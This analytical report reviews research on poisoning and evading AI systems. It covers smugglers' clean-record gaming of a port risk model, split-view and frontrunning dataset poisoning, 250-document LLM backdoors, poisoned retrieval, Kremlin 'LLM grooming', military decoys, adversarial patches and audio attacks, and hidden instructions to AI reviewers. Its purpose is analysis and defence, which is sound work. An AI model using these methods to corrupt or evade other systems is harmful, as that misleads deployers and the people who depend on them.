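
### A clean record first

The NIST taxonomy also lists clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but honest people label them correctly. A patient smuggler can do something similar by building a good trading record before he smuggles anything. Suppose the port estimates an importer's risk as

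r = (k + 1) / (n + 50),

where n is the number of past shipments and k is the number in which officers found contraband. A new importer starts at 1/50, or 2 per cent. A front company that brings in 150 honest containers over three years gets down to 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. It can sell the goods, so the record may cost the gang very little. An audit of the data would find no false entry, because there isn't one. The mistake is to assume that the next shipment will resemble the last 150.

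The company's calculated risk depends heavily on what the port counts as a clean shipment. If the port counts only containers that officers opened, and they open one in 50, the company has three clean inspections and its risk is 1/53, or 1.9 per cent. If the port counts every container that left without incident, successful smuggling also improves the company's record, because the port records each load of cocaine that gets through as an honest delivery.

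When officers do open the company's containers during its honest years, the scans enter the training set as examples of ordinary cargo. The next model may then also give lower scores to other importers who pack the same way.

### Getting into web-scale training data

Many attackers can publish a web page that might end up in a large model's training data, but few can bribe the people who assemble that data. By 2023, hundreds of papers had studied the effects of altering a training set, assuming that an attacker could do so. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether that assumption was realistic.

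The first method Carlini and colleagues describe is to buy expired domains that a training collection still lists. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million captioned images, which each developer downloads separately. An attacker who buys one of the domains can replace its images, but not their captions. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the developer downloads something other than what the curator saw. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M's images, or about 40,000, and that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of each of the ten collections they examined.

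The second method, frontrunning, works on sites such as Wikipedia, where editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. Developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site, and the software that makes these snapshots copies articles in a published order. An attacker can therefore predict when the software will reach a given article and make a false edit just before. Editors soon correct the live page, but the snapshot keeps the false version.

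Carlini and colleagues did not poison anything, and they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten collections adopted integrity checks, which compare a fingerprint of each downloaded file with one taken when the curator listed it. The researchers also supplied a fix for the most popular downloading tool. Integrity checks make split-view poisoning much harder, but they reject pictures that a website has only resized, and they don't protect against a page that was already false when the curator first saw it.

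### How many documents does a backdoor need?

In earlier experiments on language models, the attacker had usually controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If an attack requires a fixed share, larger models are safer. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and a bigger model would require more.

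Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

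The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution. The rarity of the trigger probably matters too, because if ordinary documents never contain the phrase, adding millions more gives the model no evidence against the hidden rule.

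The backdoor in the main experiment made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. In a second experiment, the researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. In a third, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to instructions, so that the trigger made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

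None of these backdoors would give a smuggler what he needs, which is a fluent summary that leaves out the cocaine-processing solvents. An officer would immediately notice a summary in gibberish or unexpected German, and a model that answers dangerous requests helps its user, not the smuggler. Souly and colleagues review a 2023 attack that comes somewhat closer to corrupting an assessment. Another team used as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make an older language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Such an attack could make every report that mentions a particular company sound unfavourable.

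A backdoor planted at the start might also disappear before the model reaches a customer. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test their pretraining backdoors against the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not shown a complete attack. They also leave open whether a more complicated behaviour would take more documents. Their result is a good reason to stop treating a dataset's size as protection, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a commercial model lie about a chosen subject.

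### Corrupting what a system looks up

Poisoning a document collection avoids most of these difficulties because the attacker does not have to affect training. Many systems answer a question by searching a collection and giving the best matches to a language model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The port's summariser does this when it checks an importer's website.

The false passage must rank high enough for the system to retrieve it, and must then steer the answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack called PoisonedRAG that does both. A simple way to rank high is to begin the passage with the question the attacker expects, since search software looks for text that resembles the question.

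Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, inserted PoisonedRAG passages for 100 general-knowledge questions. Their system retrieved five passages for each question and gave them to a language model with 8 billion parameters. With one poisoned passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the 100 responses. With five, it appeared in 96, because the poisoned passages can take every place and leave the model with no unpoisoned evidence.

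Counting every response that mentions the false answer overstates the damage, because a response may mention it only to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong had a second language model judge whether each response endorsed the false answer, the count for one passage fell from 60 to 35, with nine more uncertain. Telling the model being tested to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsements to 61, so a warning in the instructions can make the problem worse.

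*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a task closer to professional analysis than answering general-knowledge questions. The target was an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The hypotheses and scoring thresholds were fixed before the first attack. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the false value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal. With five false passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions (22 per cent). Even a single false passage reached the model every time, so getting the model to read a false passage was much easier than getting it to adopt the false value.

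The 22 per cent is not directly comparable with Dahal and Xiong's figures, because the systems, questions and scoring all differ. Under attack, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. The small drop in assertiveness is the more worrying result for a deployer, because a reader could not tell from the tone which answers were wrong.

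He's thesis also tested fake notices of amendments to the regulations, and the assistant repeated them in all 18 answers tested. Many of those answers still contained the correct value, so the main scoring method counted them as correct. A smuggler could similarly publish a fake notice that customs had reclassified a chemical as a cleaning product. The defences in the experiment included checks on where documents came from and on whether the evidence supported the answer. Every configuration with the second check refused between 69 and 80 per cent of the poisoned questions, which keeps the attack success rate low but leaves most of those questions unanswered.

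### Cases outside the laboratory

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) uses four cases to argue that poisoning is no longer hypothetical. The first two are the research on LAION and Wikipedia and a 2018 study of how altered medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The third is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. In 2016, users taught it to post abuse. Only the fourth, the Russian-linked Pravda network, looks like a state's attempt to influence AI systems, and researchers disagree about how well it works.

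The memorandum also covers military uses of poisoning and warns that a corrupted model might behave normally until a crisis. It advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan for working with data they cannot fully trust. Four such cases are weak support for that advice. Hershkovitz also makes a better argument for it, which is that attackers can often act with few resources, while defenders have no reliable way to establish that a large dataset or model is clean.

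### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper on a language model for European languages, says that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the articles. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one site, which supports the suspicion that the articles are meant for software.

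An audit by Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. The audit used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had chosen obscure ones, and had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Five per cent supported the disinformation, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

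The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so that a chatbot searching the web finds mostly bad ones. This convincingly explains why the false articles surface, but it is weaker evidence against manipulation, because an attacker would also do best on subjects nobody else had written about. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people sometimes create data voids deliberately.

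Later audits mostly fit this account. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports on the largest, which collected nearly 90,000 responses from five models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10 per cent of responses agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses disinformation risk, looked only at data voids. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of answers. Many of these answers included a warning or named the source. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 per cent of the answers that repeated it (about 34 per cent of all its answers), and Claude did so in 28 per cent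 (about 20 per cent of all its answers).

Greene and Shapiro's audit is therefore the better guide to what a member of the public will see, while GDI's is closer to the situation of an intelligence analyst who asks about a village that no newspaper has mentioned. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The answers ranged from a statement that there was no evidence to a flat assertion that Russia had captured it, so an analyst who asked once could have received either.

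### From search results to training

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a Pravda story it was never trained on. The evidence that the network has changed models through their training is much weaker. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive contained 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that training data are already compromised, but developers filter the archive before they use it.

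DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda articles, because the large open model available to it, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained before most of them appeared. When researchers gave this model the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, it completed the text almost word for word. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A successful completion shows only that the model memorised the article, which might not stop it from answering a question on the subject correctly.

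DFRLab also cites the 250-document result to show how little poisoned data it takes to corrupt a model, but the comparison is misleading. Souly and colleagues used a trigger that the rest of the training data would hardly ever contradict, whereas Pravda's articles about Ukraine compete with everything else that people have written about the war.

Better evidence that published propaganda can shift a model comes from China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues further trained a 13-billion-parameter model on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. The slant was general and did not depend on a trigger. The documents came after the model's ordinary training, so they may have had more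 influence than the same number scattered through it. But the researchers found 3.1 million documents matching state-coordinated media in a widely used training collection, making up 1.64 per cent of its Chinese text. A government that controls much of what people publish in a language can affect models without trying to poison them.

Some developers now exclude known sources of corrupted data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter that removes domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. GDI tried a similar list of 191 sites on Claude's web searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not fall, though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

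A list also covers only the sites its compilers have recognised. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, and another 31 per cent used its narratives without mentioning their source. Demos warns that propagandists also place false material on credible-looking websites, where a search tool may treat it as reliable.

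## How do armed forces attack each other's AI, and does it work?

Armed forces have much the same problem as the port. Their satellites, drones and radio receivers collect far more data than people can examine, so they use AI to choose what an analyst or commander sees. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the US military's Maven Smart System searches material from satellites, drones, data brokers and social media for people and objects of interest. The Pentagon has reportedly used AI to recommend hundreds of targets in Iran.

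Armed forces are drawn to AI analysis because it is fast. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. But 20 people cannot look at as many images as 2,000 could, so they are less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants similar tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. These included requests for software to track ships, combine satellite radar images with video, and recognise camouflaged soldiers. Most budgets were small and deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than finished systems. Probasco and colleagues advise the United States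 to respond by investing in deception and other ways of misleading Chinese sensors.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

Chinese military writers have published plans for misleading an enemy's AI, under the name "counter-AI warfare". Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an article in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, which argued that the most reliable method is to attack data, algorithms and computing power together.

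Attacks on data change what the enemy's sensors record or the data its models are trained on. Troops can use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of another, and can even imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration. They can also slip corrupted examples into the enemy's training data. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, for example to make it run fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power include missile and cyber strikes on data centres, and flooding an area with electromagnetic noise to keep the enemy's processors busy.

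Combining the three helps the attacker partly because each makes the damage from the others harder to repair. An army that suspects somebody has fooled its model needs clean data and spare computing power to retrain it.

On 1 March 2026, physical strikes hit Amazon Web Services cloud sites, as ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) recounts. An attacker can strike a data centre without knowing anything about the models that run there.

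### Decoys at Zhurihe

The PLA has also practised deception. In one night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue side opened fire on the Red side's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

The Red commander explained afterwards that his troops had set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units and soldiers. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real targets, and by firing at them Blue revealed the positions of its own guns. Acting on false positives at Zhurihe therefore left Blue open to attack, whereas a decoy container at the port only leads the customs service to make one unnecessary inspection.

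This is one exercise, and the explanation comes from the winning commander. Defense One does not report how much the AI contributed to the mistake, and human gunners looking at the same images might have fired too.

The PLA also trains its own forces to recognise deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. PLA Daily has warned that commanders can come to depend on technology, and recommends war games in which officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice from an AI system. Chinese companies sell equipment for both sides of such exercises, including full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

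### When civilian data feed a targeting system

Bresnick and Probasco argue in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that the rise of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. They list the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI to support military decisions. They also warn that the strategy could profoundly affect civilian uses of data.

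Civilians are involved because much of the data is theirs. Maven takes in social media posts and data brokers' records, and the PLA's requests include systems that would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. If an army buys phone-location records to find warehouses the enemy uses as depots, the enemy could feed the broker false records that show hundreds of phones in an empty building. Those records would also mislead a city that uses them to plan bus routes, even though the city was not the target. If the building is in fact occupied, a strike on the supposed depot may kill the people who work there.

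In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI, starting in peacetime. He thinks that recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme would be the riskiest method and the most likely to succeed. He also points out that the US military is vulnerable to poisoning because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data.

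Conti claims only that poisoning would raise the chance that a rival's model misidentifies American equipment, not that it could guarantee this. He adds that the rival might keep using the damaged system and might blame the United States if the system killed civilians. His article is a proposal and gives no example of a military model that anyone has successfully poisoned.

### RAND's test of hiding from AI

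*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such attacks would be practical. It was published by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government. In the study's scenario, American forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. AI systems examine the results, and people check what the AI reports. The enemy can alter the asset and its surroundings but cannot edit data inside the American network. The researchers point out that an enemy who could get into the network could also do more destructive things there.

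Before turning to physical attacks, Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a model helps an attacker. They trained a small neural network to sort pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it labelled 73 per cent of them correctly. They then simulated attackers with five levels of knowledge about the network, using the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly.

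| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the numbers the model had learned | 8% |
| The model's design and its training data | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even with everything kept secret, the model under attack did only slightly better than random guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time among ten equally common classes. Alecci and colleagues found that attacks often failed when the surrogate had a different design from the target, so this result looks unusually favourable to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may have been so uniform that any surrogate would closely resemble the target. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to make the two sets of data less alike, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

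They also tried two defences. The first was to train three models, each on a third of the data, and keep two in reserve in case the enemy stole the one in use. Each model was weaker because it had less data, and accuracy under the no-knowledge attack fell from 18 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent. The second was to shuffle the pixels in a way the enemy could not copy. This made attacks much less effective, but cut the model's accuracy when not under attack by 20 per cent. Gmail's scrambled file sorter lost almost no accuracy, so this larger loss supports Nasr and colleagues' doubts about using their method on harder tasks.

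#### Printed patches

Camouflage against detection models has to work on real objects. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. Using full knowledge of three detection models, they designed printed patches, which are colourful patterns meant to disrupt detection. When they added the patches to images by computer, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models.

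The printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet, they caused the software to detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly, and the patches stopped working. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at the much greater distances at which military aircraft usually operate. An army might paint a patch that size beside a fixed site, but could not attach it to a vehicle.

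The 100-foot limit is specific to that camera and those patches, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels the pattern covers. A longer lens would show the pattern clearly from higher up, and a small attack drone comes close to its target anyway. The flights were also a rough test, since none of the models had a category for Jeeps and one often classified the vehicle as a building even without a patch. Still, the side hiding the vehicle cannot choose the camera's height, angle or lens, so the patch has to work for all of them.

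Zhang and colleagues then argue that even an excellent patch would fail on video. If it hides the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the average time between detections is

1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds,

which would be enough to track the vehicle. A note to the study says that this assumes uncorrelated errors, so that each frame gives the software a fresh chance. In reality, one frame looks very much like the next. Ten minutes of video contain 18,000 frames, and the software would detect the vehicle in about 180 of them. If the errors were independent, those detections would be scattered through the ten minutes. If the patch failed only at one particular angle, all 180 could fall within six seconds, leaving the vehicle hidden for the rest of the time.

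A moving drone constantly changes its angle and distance, which would break up some of these long gaps. The true interval probably lies between the two extremes, but 3.3 seconds is not a safe figure to plan around.

#### Radar reflectors

Radar works at night and through vegetation, but its images are hard for people to read, so reading them is an attractive job for AI. Colour and printed patterns don't affect radar, but an army can instead use a corner reflector, a cheap metal object with three faces that sends a radar pulse straight back. A reflector one foot wide can look as bright as a very large object and obscure whatever is beside it.

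Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors in radar images of military vehicles and tested how well a model found and identified the vehicles. They measured this by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The model scored 57 without reflectors and 32 with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no measurable effect. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56.

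A reflector also creates a bright spot that software can find without AI, and an analyst might respond by sending a camera. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider reflectors a poor way to hide something. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could cover a whole scene. Retraining the AI helps only after the searching side has noticed the attack. The study estimates that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks, but that the time to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck.

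#### Altered speech

The last test was of software that identifies speakers in intercepted audio. On recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, the software identified the right person 82 per cent of the time. A sophisticated attack, which adds carefully computed noise that listeners cannot hear, reduced this to 70 per cent. Adding ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' "slow" attack, which lowers the sampling rate (the number of measurements per second in a recording), reduced it to 32 per cent. Even a 10 per cent cut in the rate reduced accuracy significantly, and people could not hear the difference.

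The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool software that transcribes speech. It could make the software transcribe a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But it failed when Zhang and colleagues sent the recording by radio, because static kept the software from transcribing even unaltered speech. They also mention FAKEBOB, a newer attack that targets speaker recognition. It had succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time when played aloud, though such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

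#### What RAND concluded

Zhang and colleagues conclude that computed attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker needs detailed knowledge and a practical way to deliver the attack, and a cheaper method that has nothing to do with AI often works better. Combining different sensors makes hiding objects even harder, since a printed patch has no effect on radar.

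The evidence supports this conclusion for printed patches, but the conclusion is less reassuring for a deployer than it sounds. Gilmer and colleagues had already argued that attackers will choose the simplest method that works. In the audio test, the simplest method did the most damage to the AI and left a human listener unaffected. An army that tested its speaker-recognition software only against the sophisticated attack would have measured a loss of 12 percentage points and missed the 50-point loss caused by the simplest one.

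The study also left out decoys, the method that worked at Zhurihe, because of limited time and resources and its funder's preference. Decoys avoid the main difficulties that Zhang and colleagues found, because a fake gun that looks right from every angle doesn't need to exploit a particular model. Zhang and colleagues note that many false alarms can overwhelm the searching side's staff until it has to ignore the AI system. They add that once that side recognises the decoys, it can use them as new training examples.

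The advice to keep models and training data secret has become harder to follow since 2022. The Brennan Center reports that Maven now includes Claude, a language model that Anthropic also sells to the public. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't have to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can study the public models those systems use. *Mind the Gap* (2024) concludes that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models, large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. A public model would make a better surrogate than one the enemy had to train from scratch, though it would not match the military system exactly, because that system has its own instructions and data.

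### Doctrine, exercises and combat

Doctrine is better evidence of what armies intend than of whether their attacks work. PLA writers clearly regard an enemy's AI as a target, and the PLA's requests to suppliers show that it also expects to face camouflage. Neither the writings nor the requests show that PLA troops can reliably mislead an American system.

Exercises come closer to a test, but the organisers control the conditions and decide what to publish. At Zhurihe, Red won using both decoy guns and false signals, and nobody outside the PLA can tell which of them mattered.

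Defense One reports that deception has become more important in combat in Ukraine, where sensors cover much of the battlefield, and that the PLA is learning from this. It doesn't count successful decoys or describe a case in which a decoy fooled software but would not have fooled a person. Armies used dummy tanks long before AI, so a missile wasted on a decoy does not by itself show that AI has added a weakness. An army with a working decoy also has good reason to keep it secret, and the army that fired at it is unlikely to publicize the mistake.

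AI may still make decoys more worthwhile. Identical copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake across a whole force, whereas human crews judge differently, and a faster targeting process leaves less time to question a target. However, once engineers have found the problem and developed a fix, they can send it to every copy within hours in a software update.

Controlled tests could settle more of these questions than battlefield reports. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called GARD on resisting adversarial attacks, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, has one called TrojAI on finding backdoors. Defense One recommends including real and fake targets in every major exercise. Zhang and colleagues failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had published only their best examples. They recommend that the Pentagon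 reproduce published attacks to see which ones work in practice. But the Brennan Center reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had sharply cut its agency-wide testing of major weapons systems, so independent evidence may become scarcer as armies rely more on AI.

### Is a countermeasure an attack?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has long allowed ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false signals, as long as they break no other rule. If a smokescreen sends a bomb off course, the side that dropped it is still the attacker and remains responsible for protecting civilians. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) asks whether this still holds when a pattern on a pair of sunglasses or a building changes what an AI-controlled weapon shoots at.

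A side whose operation counts as an attack must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and must not proceed if the harm would be excessive. A side that only uses a countermeasure does not have to make that calculation, but it must still distinguish civilians from military targets and take constant care to spare them.

The treaty definition of an attack requires violence, and placing a sticker is not violent. But since cyberattacks became common, lawyers have increasingly considered whether an act's effects are violent. For example, an army might hang patterned banners on buildings so that enemy drones waste their ammunition there instead of on its tanks. The army may not care whether the drones hit barns or flats, but people in the flats would be killed. Kwik compares this to false intelligence reports that Britain sent to Germany in the Second World War, which led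 German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake.

The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding text that a group of experts published in 2020, partly addresses who is responsible when one side interferes with another's weapon. The interfering side takes on an attacker's responsibilities if it knowingly directs the weapon at a target of its choice, or if it intends the weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If it merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, those responsibilities appear to stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik finds it peculiar that so much depends on intention. He proposes that foreseeable harm should decide both whether a countermeasure is an attack and which side must take the main precautions.

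Kwik's test fits the danger to civilians better, since they are equally at risk whether or not anyone meant to harm them. The test is easier to apply to the banners than to poisoning, because someone who corrupts training data may have little idea how the finished model will behave years later or where its owner will use it. Conti suggests building the hidden trigger so that it works only in clearly defined military situations, which would make the consequences easier to foresee. But he treats the law of armed conflict as a guide to good policy in peacetime, not as a binding limit.

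Hiding soldiers from an AI system looks more like camouflage than an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. Some lawyers might still call it an attack because it damages the enemy's military capability, and the question is unsettled. If the soldiers' uniforms make the system classify them as civilians or Red Cross staff, they may be breaking the rules against feigning protected status, though they often have no way of knowing how they were classified. Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a weapon detect dozens of nonexistent civilians around a target and call off its strike. He asks whether this is an ordinary ruse or a new form of human shielding.

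Missile strikes on computing power are plainly violent, so they raise a more familiar question, which is whether the target is lawful. ICT4Peace argues that a commercial data centre can become a lawful target in some circumstances, but that the public record does not establish whether the strikes on Amazon's sites were lawful. Because civilian services may run in the same buildings as military ones, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point to the decisions governments make in peacetime about where data centres go and how to protect them. ICT4Peace leaves aside whether data can be a lawful target in their own right, a question that a campaign to corrupt civilian records would raise.

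An enemy's illegal countermeasure does not release the deployer from its duties. Kwik argues that the deployer must continue to monitor its systems, intervene when they put civilians in unexpected danger, and make them resistant to interference. A deployer that releases a badly poisoned weapon could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack, even though somebody else corrupted the weapon.

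## How strong is the case for assuming an attacker?

Armies have declared enemies, so they need little persuading that an attacker exists. A hospital or an insurer may reasonably ask for an argument, which goes like this:

1. Somebody gains if the system gives a wrong output.
2. That person can reach the inputs, the data or a copy of the system.
3. Probing the system costs less than the wrong output is worth.
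4. An attack that works once will work again.
5. A deployer that has detected no attacks has only weak evidence that there were none.

An attack is worthwhile for a person or group with the motive, the access and the budget. Attackers gain more if they can reuse the attack, and weak detection removes the usual deterrent, the risk of being caught. None of this proves that an attack will happen. Most importers who could smuggle cocaine don't, but a port deals with thousands of importers, and one smuggler is enough for an attack to occur.

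The argument is about whether an attacker is present, but most of the objections are about a separate question, whether the attacker uses the methods in research papers.

### Motive and access

Motive is usually the easiest part to check. If a system looks for fraud, malware or contraband, somebody benefits from getting past it. The benefit need not be money. Some scientists, for example, hid instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

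Outsiders' access to AI systems varies much more. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with their systems. Of these, 32.8 per cent said outsiders could send queries and see the outputs, and 25.1 per cent said outsiders had no access to anything. White-box evasion was possible for 4.1 per cent of the systems and black-box evasion for 34.6 per cent.

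These figures cover only the channels respondents knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. Only 6.6 per cent said their training data was open to the public, but at least 42 per cent of those with closed data had collected some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it first. Nearly half of all respondents adapted models that someone else had trained. A customs service might also report that outsiders have no access because importers can't log in to its model, even though importers pack every container the model scans.

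People who work with a system may also misjudge who can attack it. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, asked 106 American healthcare workers how feasible it would be for various people to alter the data that a medical AI system analyses. The average rating was 5.18 for cybercriminals, 4.58 for healthcare practitioners and 2.40 for patients. Patients probably deserve a higher rating for some systems because, as Chang and colleagues point out, they supply some of the data themselves, especially in remote consultations, and may want sick leave or an insurance payment. Exaggerating a symptom takes no technical skill. The ratings are still a useful reminder that staff and suppliers often have better access than the public.

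### When does probing pay?

An attacker who thinks about money should develop an attack if

n · v · (s₁ − s₀) > C,

where C is the cost of developing it, n is how many times the attacker can use it before the deployer fixes the weakness, and v is the value of one success. The chance of success is s₀ without the attack and s₁ with it.

At the port, the system misses 5 per cent of ordinary contraband loads and 80 per cent of well-concealed ones, and the organised group's tests cost $250,000. If each load that gets through earns the group $200,000, each use of the concealment raises its expected income by $150,000. The group would have to use the concealment at least twice to cover the cost of the tests, so the case for expecting this attack depends on reuse.

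Retraining can limit reuse, since an attack built for one version of a model may fail on the next. Simple tricks tend to last longer because they don't depend on the details of one model. For example, other attackers could reuse the FRUITSHELL comment word for word.

For attacks made entirely with software, C can be a few dollars and n can be in the thousands. AI agents can lower C further, because they can rewrite a malicious file a thousand times and check each version against a scanner.

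Deployers that analyse submitted files, messages or text should therefore assume that an attacker can try many variations for almost no money. Automation helps an attacker less at the port, where each test shipment still costs $5,000.

### What does a clean record show?

Managers often reply that nobody has attacked their system yet. Suppose a manager starts out thinking that an attack during the past year is as likely as not, and that staff would have noticed one with a probability of 10 per cent. Staff noticed nothing. If we ignore false alarms, the probability that an attack took place is now

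(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

A year without a detected attack lowers the probability of an attacker only slightly, from 50 to about 47 per cent, or from 5 to about 4.5 per cent for a manager who started there. Neither result is a reason to believe in an attacker, so that belief has to come from motive, access and cost.

A clean record is better evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. If no attacks and twenty attacks were equally likely, and each attack had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, noticing none would lower the probability of twenty attacks from 50 to about 11 per cent. But if the attacks all use the same trick, their chances of discovery are not independent, because staff who can't recognise the first will probably miss the rest.

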